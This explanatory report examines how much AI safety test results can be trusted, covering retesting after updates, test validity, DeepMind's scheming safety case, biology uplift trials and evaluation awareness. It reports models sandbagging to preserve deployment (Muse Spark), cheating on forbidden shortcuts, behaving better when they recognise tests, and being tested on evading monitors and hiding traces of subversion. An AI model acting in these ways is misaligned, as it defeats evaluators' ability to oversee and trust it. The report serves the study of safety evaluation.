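"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means nobody may use the result for new decisions until someone reruns the test, though the result can still support an existing release up to a stated deadline. "Invalid" means the evidence no longer supports the claim at all.

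Suppose a shop changes its customer-service chatbot's system prompt from "Only answer questions about orders" to "Try to help with any question". The shop classes this as a minor change, but it still has to rerun its refusal test because the test's entry in the register lists the system prompt as critical. It doesn't have to repeat its security review, which found that the database server blocks access to other customers' records whatever the chatbot requests. The review's entry lists the server software and its permissions but not the prompt. This is reasonable because the server enforces the rule itself. If the only protection had been an instruction telling the chatbot to keep records private, the review would have depended on the prompt too.

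If an entry lists no dependencies, Srivastava requires a retest after any change larger than a patch, so developers can't avoid work by leaving the list blank.

*R-BED* is an untested proposal by a single author. Srivastava presents the table as illustrative defaults and demonstrates it only on an invented refund system. Using it also requires judging how large a change is and what each result depends on, and both are easy to get wrong. If the shop had called its new prompt a patch, the refusal test would have needed only a review, although prompts can have large effects. One pass of fine-tuning on harmless data might also look minor, but it made the worst responses of GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly six times as common. Before 2025, few people would have guessed that a model's answers to questions about world domination depended on the security of the code in its training data.

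### Small changes that add up

Srivastava acknowledges that the register also fails to account for how patches add up. Under the table's rules, a developer could patch a "relevant" part fifty times without a review. Srivastava leaves each organisation to set its own limit on cumulative change.

Retesting after every update can miss a gradual rise in failures if the developer compares each version only with the one before. Suppose a chatbot fails on 5% of harmful requests and each update adds half a percentage point. On a test of 440 requests, the number used by Fraser and colleagues, that is about two extra failures per update, which could easily be chance. After ten updates, the failure rate has doubled to 10%, and failures on the test have risen from 22 to 44. A developer who compares the latest version with the original will probably notice the increase, so it's worth keeping the original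 results and a working copy of the original system.

Developers often release a series of updates to the same system. OpenAI, for example, released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and these often combined many smaller adjustments to the training process.

### Systems that learn while in use

All of this assumes that the system stays the same between updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers systems whose weights change continually as people use them. Memory and retrieval, by contrast, give the model new text to read without changing its weights. A developer can delete a retrieved document that causes harm, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

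One of its examples is a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from what satisfies its users. Many people who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, such as testing their own company's security. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant might learn to give way whenever someone objects, even though nobody attacked it or decided to change it. The results of a refusal test from the day of release would then no longer describe how the assistant behaves.

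The initiative suggests logging what the model learns and setting drift bounds, which would trigger a new evaluation once the model had moved a certain distance from its tested state. Neither method is fully developed, and distance is hard to define because a small change in weights can have a large effect on behaviour. If the model is tested frequently, it might also learn from the tests how to pass them. A developer could avoid this by testing a frozen copy and then discarding it, but the result would apply only to that copy, and the live model would already be changing.

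These thought experiments include no measurements. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning had not yet reached leading models at scale. Memory already causes a milder version of the problem. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

### How much to retest

The main argument for full retesting is that changes have effects nobody expected, and partial retesting covers only the effects that somebody thought of. The main argument against it is that it takes money and time. If a developer has to repeat weeks of expert red-teaming before releasing a fix for a flawed filter, attackers can exploit the flaw during those weeks.

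A rough rule is to skip a retest only if:

chance that the change caused a problem the retest would find × harm the problem would do < cost of the retest

Suppose that an expert red-team exercise costs $200,000 and that an undetected hole would do $5 million of damage. If there is a 1% chance that a small prompt change opened such a hole, the expected harm is $50,000, so the exercise isn't worth repeating. If the chance is 20% after fine-tuning, the expected harm is $1 million, and the exercise is worth repeating. An automated refusal test that costs $50 is worth repeating if the chance is above one in 100,000. These numbers are invented, and in practice the chance is a guess, so this comparison is least helpful where the possible harm is enormous.

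This is a reason to run the cheap automated tests on the complete updated system after every change, and to save the expensive ones for changes that could plausibly affect their results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar mix for outside audits: automated monitoring of things that change quickly, a review after each major release or serious incident, and periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as safety culture. It also says every audit finding should state the conditions under which it is valid and lapse automatically when a key assumption fails, because a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

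A developer who retests selectively should also rerun a few randomly chosen tests that the latest change supposedly didn't affect. If one of those results changes by more than chance would explain, the developer's list of dependencies is probably incomplete, and other results that seemed safe to keep may need rechecking.

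## Does the test resemble the system's actual use?

Most tests only partly resemble real use, and a grader has to work out which differences matter. Suppose a developer asks a language model virology questions to find out whether a chatbot built on it could help an amateur make a virus. The developer tests the bare model, but the public will use a product with filters and web search. The questions require knowledge, while making a virus also requires laboratory skill. Experts wrote the questions, but an amateur may not know what to ask. The test takes an afternoon, while the real work takes weeks and involves many failed experiments.

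A test can differ from real use in the system, the task, the users or the setting, and a difference in any of these can make the result a poor guide. In 2025 researchers ran a test much closer to real use, in which amateurs worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Models that did very well on written biology questions made no clear difference to how many amateurs completed the work.

### Construct validity and transfer

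Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives examples of strong and weak construct validity. A system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina examines visible signs of the disease itself, and eye specialists can check its answers. A hiring system might predict just as accurately how long applicants will stay in a job. But if an employer takes a short predicted stay as a sign of poor diligence, the system is not measuring what the employer thinks it is, because people also leave jobs over bad conditions or better offers.

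Transfer is the degree to which a test result holds in real use. The eye system could have excellent construct validity and still transfer badly to a clinic with blurrier photographs or different patients. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives two relevant conditions. The test inputs have to represent those the system will receive in use, and good performance has to extend beyond the examples in the test.

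The same flaw can make a score inaccurate or limit where it applies, depending on the claim. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a token limit. If the claim is about what a model can do, a low limit makes the score a bad measure of that ability. If the claim is only about the model with that limit, the score may be accurate but won't apply to users who can afford more tokens.

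*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard checks. Scores on tests of the same ability should agree, and they should agree less with scores on tests of other abilities. If models' scores on a hacking test rise and fall exactly with their scores on a history quiz, the hacking test may only be measuring each model's general ability. Mukundan and colleagues warn that agreement between tests is not enough, since several tests can share the same bias.

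### What reviews of benchmarks have found

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) is a systematic review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. It examines construct validity, meaning whether a benchmark measures what its designers say it does. The reviewers concluded that the field needs better practices for showing this, and published a checklist for designers. The review covers language-model benchmarks in general, so it is only indirect evidence about safety tests.

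*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks, recording which risks each one covered, how it quantified them, and how it connected its measurements to the world. Of these, 170 tested only for risks the designers already knew about, using preset triggers such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 searched for new versions of familiar problems, and only two looked for entirely unforeseen ones. Only 72 of the 210 stated which risks they left out.

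The scores were also hard to translate into estimates of harm. In 166 of the benchmarks, the main or only measure was the proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguished between more and less serious harms, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for how they made the distinction.

A failure rate also omits how often people make harmful requests. Yu and colleagues recommend combining the two:

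harmful answers per day = messages per day × share of messages that are harmful requests × failure rate on those requests

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a homework helper and a general chatbot each receive a million messages a day and each fail on 2% of harmful requests. If one in 100,000 messages to the homework helper is a harmful request, it gives a harmful answer about once every five days. If the rate for the chatbot is one in 1,000, it gives 20 harmful answers a day, even though the two systems have identical benchmark scores. This calculation treats all harmful answers as equal, so it is a poor way to judge rare disasters.

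Some developers of these benchmarks are aware of the problem. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five safety-benchmark developers and found a gap between how useful benchmarks are meant to be and how useful they are in practice for judging deployed systems, with no clear way to close it. Five interviews can't show how common this view is, but it fits the counts from the larger reviews.

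### DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot scheme

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on tests whose relevance was in doubt. Google DeepMind argued that, to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness (some understanding of its own circumstances and how to use that understanding). It concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, because the model did badly on five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness.

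*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* is the work of six reviewers who each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They praised DeepMind for making a definite claim that avoided the harder problem of proving that the model's aims were good. They also praised its thoughtful tests, which it released for others to use, and its unusual openness about possible weaknesses in its own argument.

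The reviewers asked separately whether the tests captured the ability (proxy validity), whether Gemini had clearly done badly on them (test performance), and whether this showed that it lacked the ability in deployment (transfer). They rated how strongly the evidence supported a "yes" to each:

| Question | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy validity | Moderate | Weak |
| Test performance | Moderate | Moderate |
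| Transfer | Weak | Weak |

Two of the stealth tests provided most of the evidence. One required the model to do something subversive and then remove the traces, and the other required it to word forbidden content so that a monitoring system would miss it. A scheming model would need skills like these, so a model's failure is evidence against its ability to scheme. Another test measured whether the model could steer people towards a bad decision without their noticing, which depends on persuasion as much as stealth. Models succeeded 35–56% of the time.

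Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness required the model to realise that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file, so the 11 amounted to about three distinct tests. A model might fail those nine because it gives up easily or handles tools badly, even if it understands its situation well. Each test also took place mostly within a single session, so it could not detect awareness that builds up through memory. The stealth tests mainly examined the model by itself, while a deployed agent also has tools, stored information and other software.

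The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a coding error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. These counterexamples are imperfect because both were accidents, while DeepMind's argument was about deliberate scheming, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike case shows that one approved change can do severe damage under ordinary oversight. A scheming model might need to get only one such change approved, which takes less stealth than hiding for months.

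DeepMind had already acknowledged that its tests might be too hard or too specific, and that it had few human scores to compare with the model's. It clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but the published review quotes no reply. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. They judged it by the standards of a deployment decision, which is harsh if it was only research. They also said the safety case's shortcomings reflect the state of the whole field.

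These tests therefore gave limited evidence about whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe to use throughout Google. The reviewers suggest either testing the whole deployed agent or narrowing the claim to the system DeepMind tested.

### Biology questions and laboratory trials

In biology, researchers have compared a proxy with a laboratory trial much closer to the real task. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an article for the testing organisation METR (2026) by one of the trial's co-authors. This result raised the possibility that a model could guide an amateur through making a virus.

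In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The models had their safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model.

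Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without (6.6%). On one of those tasks, growing human cells, 68.8% of the model users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The model users also tended to get further, and at 21 of 22 intermediate steps a larger share of them succeeded.

So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it doesn't show that the models didn't help. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect in these conditions, but weak evidence against a modest one.

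Novices gained much more from models on computer-based work than in the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study with 57 novices and eight sets of tasks, including written questions and programming. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which compares this study with the laboratory trial, reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

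Several things could explain the gap. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Participants also used the models in different ways, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Both groups considered YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a manual technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

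But the hands-on work wasn't the only difficulty. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the task of assembling two loops of DNA. The original analysis recorded that 56 of the 60 model users who requested materials had requested the right pieces, but only 12 succeeded. This suggested that nearly all had good advice and that most then failed at the bench. Their notebooks showed that many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. On their last attempt, 27 used a wrong combination and four others used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), instead of 21% (12 of 56).

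This affects how far the result applies to newer models. Better advice wouldn't help much if clumsiness was the main barrier, but the barrier should shrink as models improve if wrong advice was a large part of it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience was never much protection, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this argument some support, because more than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher.

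### Even a trial is a proxy

The laboratory trial is closer to the real danger than a written test is, but it still differs from it. Hong and colleagues gave participants an equipped laboratory and let them do the tasks separately, so nobody had to obtain materials or carry out the whole process. That makes success easier than it would be for an attacker. On the other hand, participants had only four hours of training in using models, could not study outside the sessions, and had no teammates. METR's author writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

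The choice of participants also matters. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study that invited over 7,000 people and obtained 527 usable teams of non-experts. The organisers tried to balance experience with language models across three groups, so that a difference between groups would not just reflect who was better at prompting. But volunteers recruited through universities and social media may be less persistent than a determined attacker, and a study of non-experts can't show how much a model would help a trained biologist.

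A trial of laboratory success also measures harm in the world only indirectly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would imply if a future repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These are only opinions, but they show that a fivefold effect in a trial need not mean a fivefold increase in risk.

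The comparison group determines what a trial can show. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of its model Beam in which 20 people planned how to reconstruct a virus, ten with Beam and ten with an existing model, Kimi K3. This design estimates how much Beam's release would add to the existing danger. It can't show how much either model helps compared with using no AI, because equal results could have meant that both were useless or that both were very helpful. Reflection notes that the results were not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

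Developers rely on proxies partly because trials are slow. A team of four worked for over a year on the trial by Hong and colleagues, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Cost is less of an obstacle, since a trial can cost less than building a benchmark. METR puts the trial at $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for one well-known biology benchmark and an estimated $0.4 million for another. The METR author proposes running trials perhaps every six months to check the benchmarks that developers use in between. This seems sensible for models whose developers can tighten safeguards later, but less so for a model whose release nobody can reverse.

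Better benchmarks can make tests somewhat more like actual use. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because older benchmarks use images selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. Other new tests measure abilities much less directly related to harm. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a test of whether a model can invent new methods for problems such as predicting protein stability. OpenAI calls this a "useful proxy" for creativity that might lead to unanticipated threats. That may be true, but a low score would give little reassurance about any particular weapon.

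### Which way does a proxy err?

Biology question tests made models look more useful to novices than they proved to be in the laboratory. Tests in other fields do not necessarily exaggerate the danger. In hacking, for instance, an agent can carry out the attack itself, so success doesn't depend on a novice understanding its advice or learning a manual skill. A hacking test can still exaggerate the danger if nobody defends the network, as in AISI's Zero Energy, or understate it if the model runs out of tokens.

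Tests of safeguards often make a system look safer than it is. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that refusal rates on single questions may be a poor guide to how a system behaves in long conversations, when using tools, or against attackers who adapt. A chatbot might refuse a request made outright but comply when the user builds up to it over twenty messages.

A bad score is good evidence that a model lacks an ability if the test exaggerates what the model can do, but it is much less reassuring if the test understates it. DeepMind's admission that its stealth tests might be too hard was therefore important, because a model could fail them and still be capable of an easier kind of scheming that does real damage.

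### When an unrealistic test is still useful

An unrealistic test can be very useful for supporting a claim that a model can't do something, if the test makes the task easier than it would be in actual use. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy even though the conditions favoured the attacker, so it would be surprising if Sol broke into the same network with defenders present and a worse starting position.

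For some years biology benchmarks worked the same way. Answering a question about an experiment is usually easier than doing the experiment, so while models scored below experts, developers could use the results to help rule out serious danger. Once models began to outperform the experts, the benchmarks could no longer help rule it out. But a high score doesn't show that a model can do the real work either, so developers need a test that more closely resembles that work.

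When a model fails a test despite generous help, the failure is convincing evidence that it lacks the ability only if the help removed the obstacles it would face in practice. If testers give a model a program's source code and the exact location of a flaw, and it still fails to write an exploit after a hundred attempts, that is strong evidence, provided the tools worked and the model had enough tokens. If the testing software crashed every time the model tried to run its code, the hundred failures are almost no evidence. The model also has to be trying, which is hard to establish if it can recognise a test.

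### Questions about the configuration

A grader can find many mismatches by asking a few practical questions:

- Did the testers use the product that people will use, with the same system prompt, filters and web search? *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that a model's output changes with the way people access it and with whether it can search the web, and that accuracy scores miss some of these differences.
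- Which languages did they test, and which do the users speak? An average over seven languages can hide one in which the model often gives harmful answers.
- Which tools did the model have? A model that can't work out a password by itself may not need to if it can search the company's files.
- What could the system do without a person's approval? The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case point out that an employee may give a model access that it could never have obtained by its own efforts.
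- Could the system remember earlier sessions, and how long did each test last? A ten-minute test may miss problems that build up over weeks.

As with updates, a mismatch matters only if it could plausibly change the result. If a hospital gives the tested system access to patient records, the published score doesn't cover the new ways the system could leak them. The hospital could run a smaller test on its own configuration, using invented patient records. Until it does, it should limit the safety claim to the version without access to records.

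## Does a model behave in a test as it does in use?

A recent and realistic test can still mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that would misbehave in ordinary use might behave well while it thinks testers are watching. On a test of a dangerous ability, it might sandbag, which means underperform on purpose. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks a model might do this because it is reluctant to be dishonest, or because a low score would help it get released or avoid closer monitoring.

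A model may recognise a test without saying so, and it may recognise a test and say so without behaving any differently. The result is misleading only if the model's behaviour changes. Most published figures are about whether models recognise tests or say that they do, because this is much easier to measure than a change in behaviour.

### Recognising a test

Researchers usually check whether a model can tell a test from real use by showing it transcripts of both and asking which are which. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, as The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On transcripts of agents using tools, it scored 0.95 and human reviewers scored 0.996.

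*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 746 transcripts to 12 models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at telling tests from real use. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than its predecessors. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones because the transcripts were different, and the choice of transcripts affects the results. About 11% of the variation in the models' answers was due to which model had written the real-use conversations. The scores are also closer to an upper limit on everyday awareness of being tested than to an estimate of it, since a model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted.

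### Saying so

Developers also count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did this and how well it could recognise tests when asked. Separate copies of the model, asked to classify its transcripts, identified at least 98.9% of those from standard tests as tests and mistook 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations for tests. But in tests of whether it behaved as intended, the model wrote that it was being tested in only 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the test. Counting these mentions can therefore greatly underestimate how many tests a model could recognise.

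Testers have still distrusted their own results when a model often said it was being tested. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of scenarios meant to tempt Claude Haiku 4.5 into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone, because the model had often said that it recognised the test (system card, quoted in Willison, 2025). In early 2026 the testing organisation Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. But the model talked about being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments (system card, reported in Ivanov, *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*).

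When a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, it is harder to tell whether it has noticed. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) recorded the internal activity of six open models on prompts that mentioned a real user and on matching prompts that mentioned an AI evaluator. They used the average difference between the two as a measure of awareness. In every model, this measure separated test questions from real users' messages, with a score above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers on an honesty test showed no sign of awareness, and the measure barely predicted which answers did show it (the correlation was always below 0.19).

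Models might also learn to keep thoughts about being tested out of their written reasoning. They were bad at this in early 2026. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes an OpenAI-led study in which 13 models tried to alter their reasoning as instructed and succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. This gives some support to counts of how often models of that generation mention being tested. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' thoughts to keep getting harder to monitor, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

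### Acting on it

The direct way to measure the effect on behaviour is to give a model matching tasks that differ only in how much they look like a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) calls the difference in results the safety validity gap:

gap = |safety score when the task looks like a test − safety score when it looks like real use|

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found evidence that a model can behave better when it thinks it is being tested. They trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions such as lying or secretly breaking rules, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. The training also made the model talk more explicitly about being tested. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, covert actions became more common when the researchers removed this talk from the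 model's reasoning and rarer when they added it. Some of the improvement may therefore have been limited to tests.

A small experiment suggests that a recent model cheats much less when told it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When one added line said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws, which makes its low rate of cheating on tasks designed to tempt it less reassuring.

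The most direct report of sandbagging concerns Meta's model Muse Spark. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, the model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning during Apollo's tests and underperformed to preserve its deployment.

Other studies have found little or no effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), who found that only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% depending on the context. It also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that models' stated awareness of being tested had limited effect on their behaviour. The effect seems to vary between models, so a developer can't assume that a finding about one model applies to another.

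Awareness of being tested can even make a model look worse. In November 2026 Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in an OpenAI safety test and in similar real cases from OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that every model heeded the warnings less often in the test than in the real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models said they were being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and 4.6–23.5% of real cases.

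The models seem to have done badly partly because they misidentified the purpose of the test. When a model correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it mistook the test for one about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, it succeeded 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it treated the warning as a trick. The runs with the wrong identification may also have been harder in other ways, and the researchers could match test cases to real ones only approximately. Still, a bad result from a model that recognises the test does not prove that the model behaves as badly in use.

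### What a clean result is then worth

The likelihood ratio depends on how often an unsafe model would pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe model passes a test 95% of the time. An unsafe model passes 20% of the time if it doesn't notice the test, and 95% of the time if it notices and hides its faults. If *r* is the probability that an unsafe model would notice and hide them, then:

likelihood ratio of a pass = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 × *r* + 0.20 × (1 − *r*))

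| *r* | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is safe, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.75 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 52% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |

Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this. If an unsafe model that notices one test would notice them all, the ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ *r*, however many tests the model passes. At *r* = 0.5, a reader who started at even odds would be at most 67% confident that the model is safe, even after it passed a hundred tests.

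Developers don't know *r*, and the rate at which a model notices tests is not an estimate of it, because a safe model can notice every test and still behave well. Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2 are closer to an estimate than most. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states to judge whether awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice, and found that it did in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed. The audit overstates the model's safety if awareness mostly made it more careful, and understates it if the model mostly took more liberties because it thought nothing was real.

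### Tests built from real usage

Williams and colleagues tried to avoid the problem with tests that look almost exactly like real use. They took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. They used automated graders to measure how often each kind of misbehaviour occurred in these responses, and treated that rate as a forecast for the new model. After release, they ran the same graders on real conversations to check the forecast. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models.

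GPT-5.2 showed about as much awareness in these simulations as in real use, within a factor of 2.6 on each of three measures. Where the real rate of some kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

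The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were better in only 11 of 20 categories than assuming that nothing would change. The worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers mostly blame differences between their simulation and the real product, which they may be able to fix.

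Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and services that change. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, and an automated judge compared the simulated runs with real ones. At first, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model could use the original conversation, a copy of the code and other records.

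Rare disasters are harder to detect. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of including one. Old conversations also can't show what a model would do with powers its predecessor didn't have. Outside testers don't have a company's private records, which can make their forecasts less accurate. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of older chats, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data.

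### Realism checks, monitoring and model internals

Testers have to invent scenarios for dangerous situations that seldom appear in real records, and they can check whether models find those scenarios realistic. AISI made its testing environment so realistic that models couldn't reliably tell real tasks run inside it from actual use. But when asked, models could still reliably recognize alignment tests from the tasks themselves. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models that were told they were in real use still indicated that they were in a test 15% to 55% of the time.

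Monitoring after release observes the model in real use, so it doesn't depend on a test that imitates real use convincingly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company first gave a long-running model to a limited internal group and, through monitoring, found failures that its pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. Starting with a small group limits the damage from such failures, but a model may also notice that it is being monitored. Business Standard reports Anthropic's concern that models may understand how they are overseen better than researchers believe.

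Researchers can also suppress a model's internal signal of being tested and see whether it still behaves well. *EvalDetectBench* lists several experiments in which strengthening or suppressing such signals changed safety-relevant behaviour. If good behaviour survives the suppression, *r* is probably lower than it would otherwise seem. But researchers may suppress the wrong signal, or only part of the right one. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that nobody has a reliable way to match what a model represents internally with what it says and does. Strong interventions can also break the model. One model Heidari and colleagues tested gave empty answers at some settings. Outsiders usually can't do these experiments on the leading closed models.

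### Are behavioural tests losing their value?

The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in a 2026 statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* also reports more favourable views. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the research nonprofit Transluce, considers evaluation results among the industry's best evidence about safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, thinks there is "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of any very long-term goal.

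Selsam's argument depends on models becoming more situationally aware, and it is strongest if they also act on what they notice. Stosz's claim is comparative, so it can be true even if the best evidence is weak. He also says it is hard to know at any given time whether evaluations are sufficient. Mallen's conclusion is about why current models cheat, and it is apparently based on cases in which they did a task in a way nobody wanted. He says it is very difficult to learn much from a test about how a model behaves outside that specific setting.

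All three could be right. The simulations by Williams and colleagues are good evidence that developers can still test a model's everyday behaviour without making it much more suspicious than usual. They don't address Selsam's concern about a model that gets a rare chance to do serious harm and believes nobody will notice, because realistic tests of that situation are the hardest to build.

How much this matters also depends on how dangerous the model would be if the tests were wrong. A post from Redwood Research argues that current assessments of whether models are misaligned aren't critical, because Mythos-level models seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. Its author thinks later models may be more misaligned and better at evading detection, and is unsure whether current techniques alone would reliably catch a misaligned leading model about a year from now.

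## How reliable is the method that produced the result?

A method is reliable if it gives the same answer when it measures the same thing again. Reliability differs from construct validity, which is whether the method measures the right thing. The automated grader in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study marked many single-letter answers as unsafe. It could make the same mistake on every run, and its scores would then be repeatable but wrong. Anyone judging the evidence therefore needs to know how much a method's answer varies by chance and how often the method misses real failures.

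### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a developer sends 299 requests to a chatbot and gets no harmful answers. If the chatbot fails with probability *p* on each request, the chance of 299 clean answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^299. At a failure rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. For any number of clean trials *n* and confidence level *c*:

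upper bound on the failure rate = 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*)

Srivastava calculates that, at 95% confidence, 29 trials without a failure put the failure rate below 0.10, 299 put it below 0.01, and 2,995 put it below 0.001. The true rate may be far lower than these bounds.

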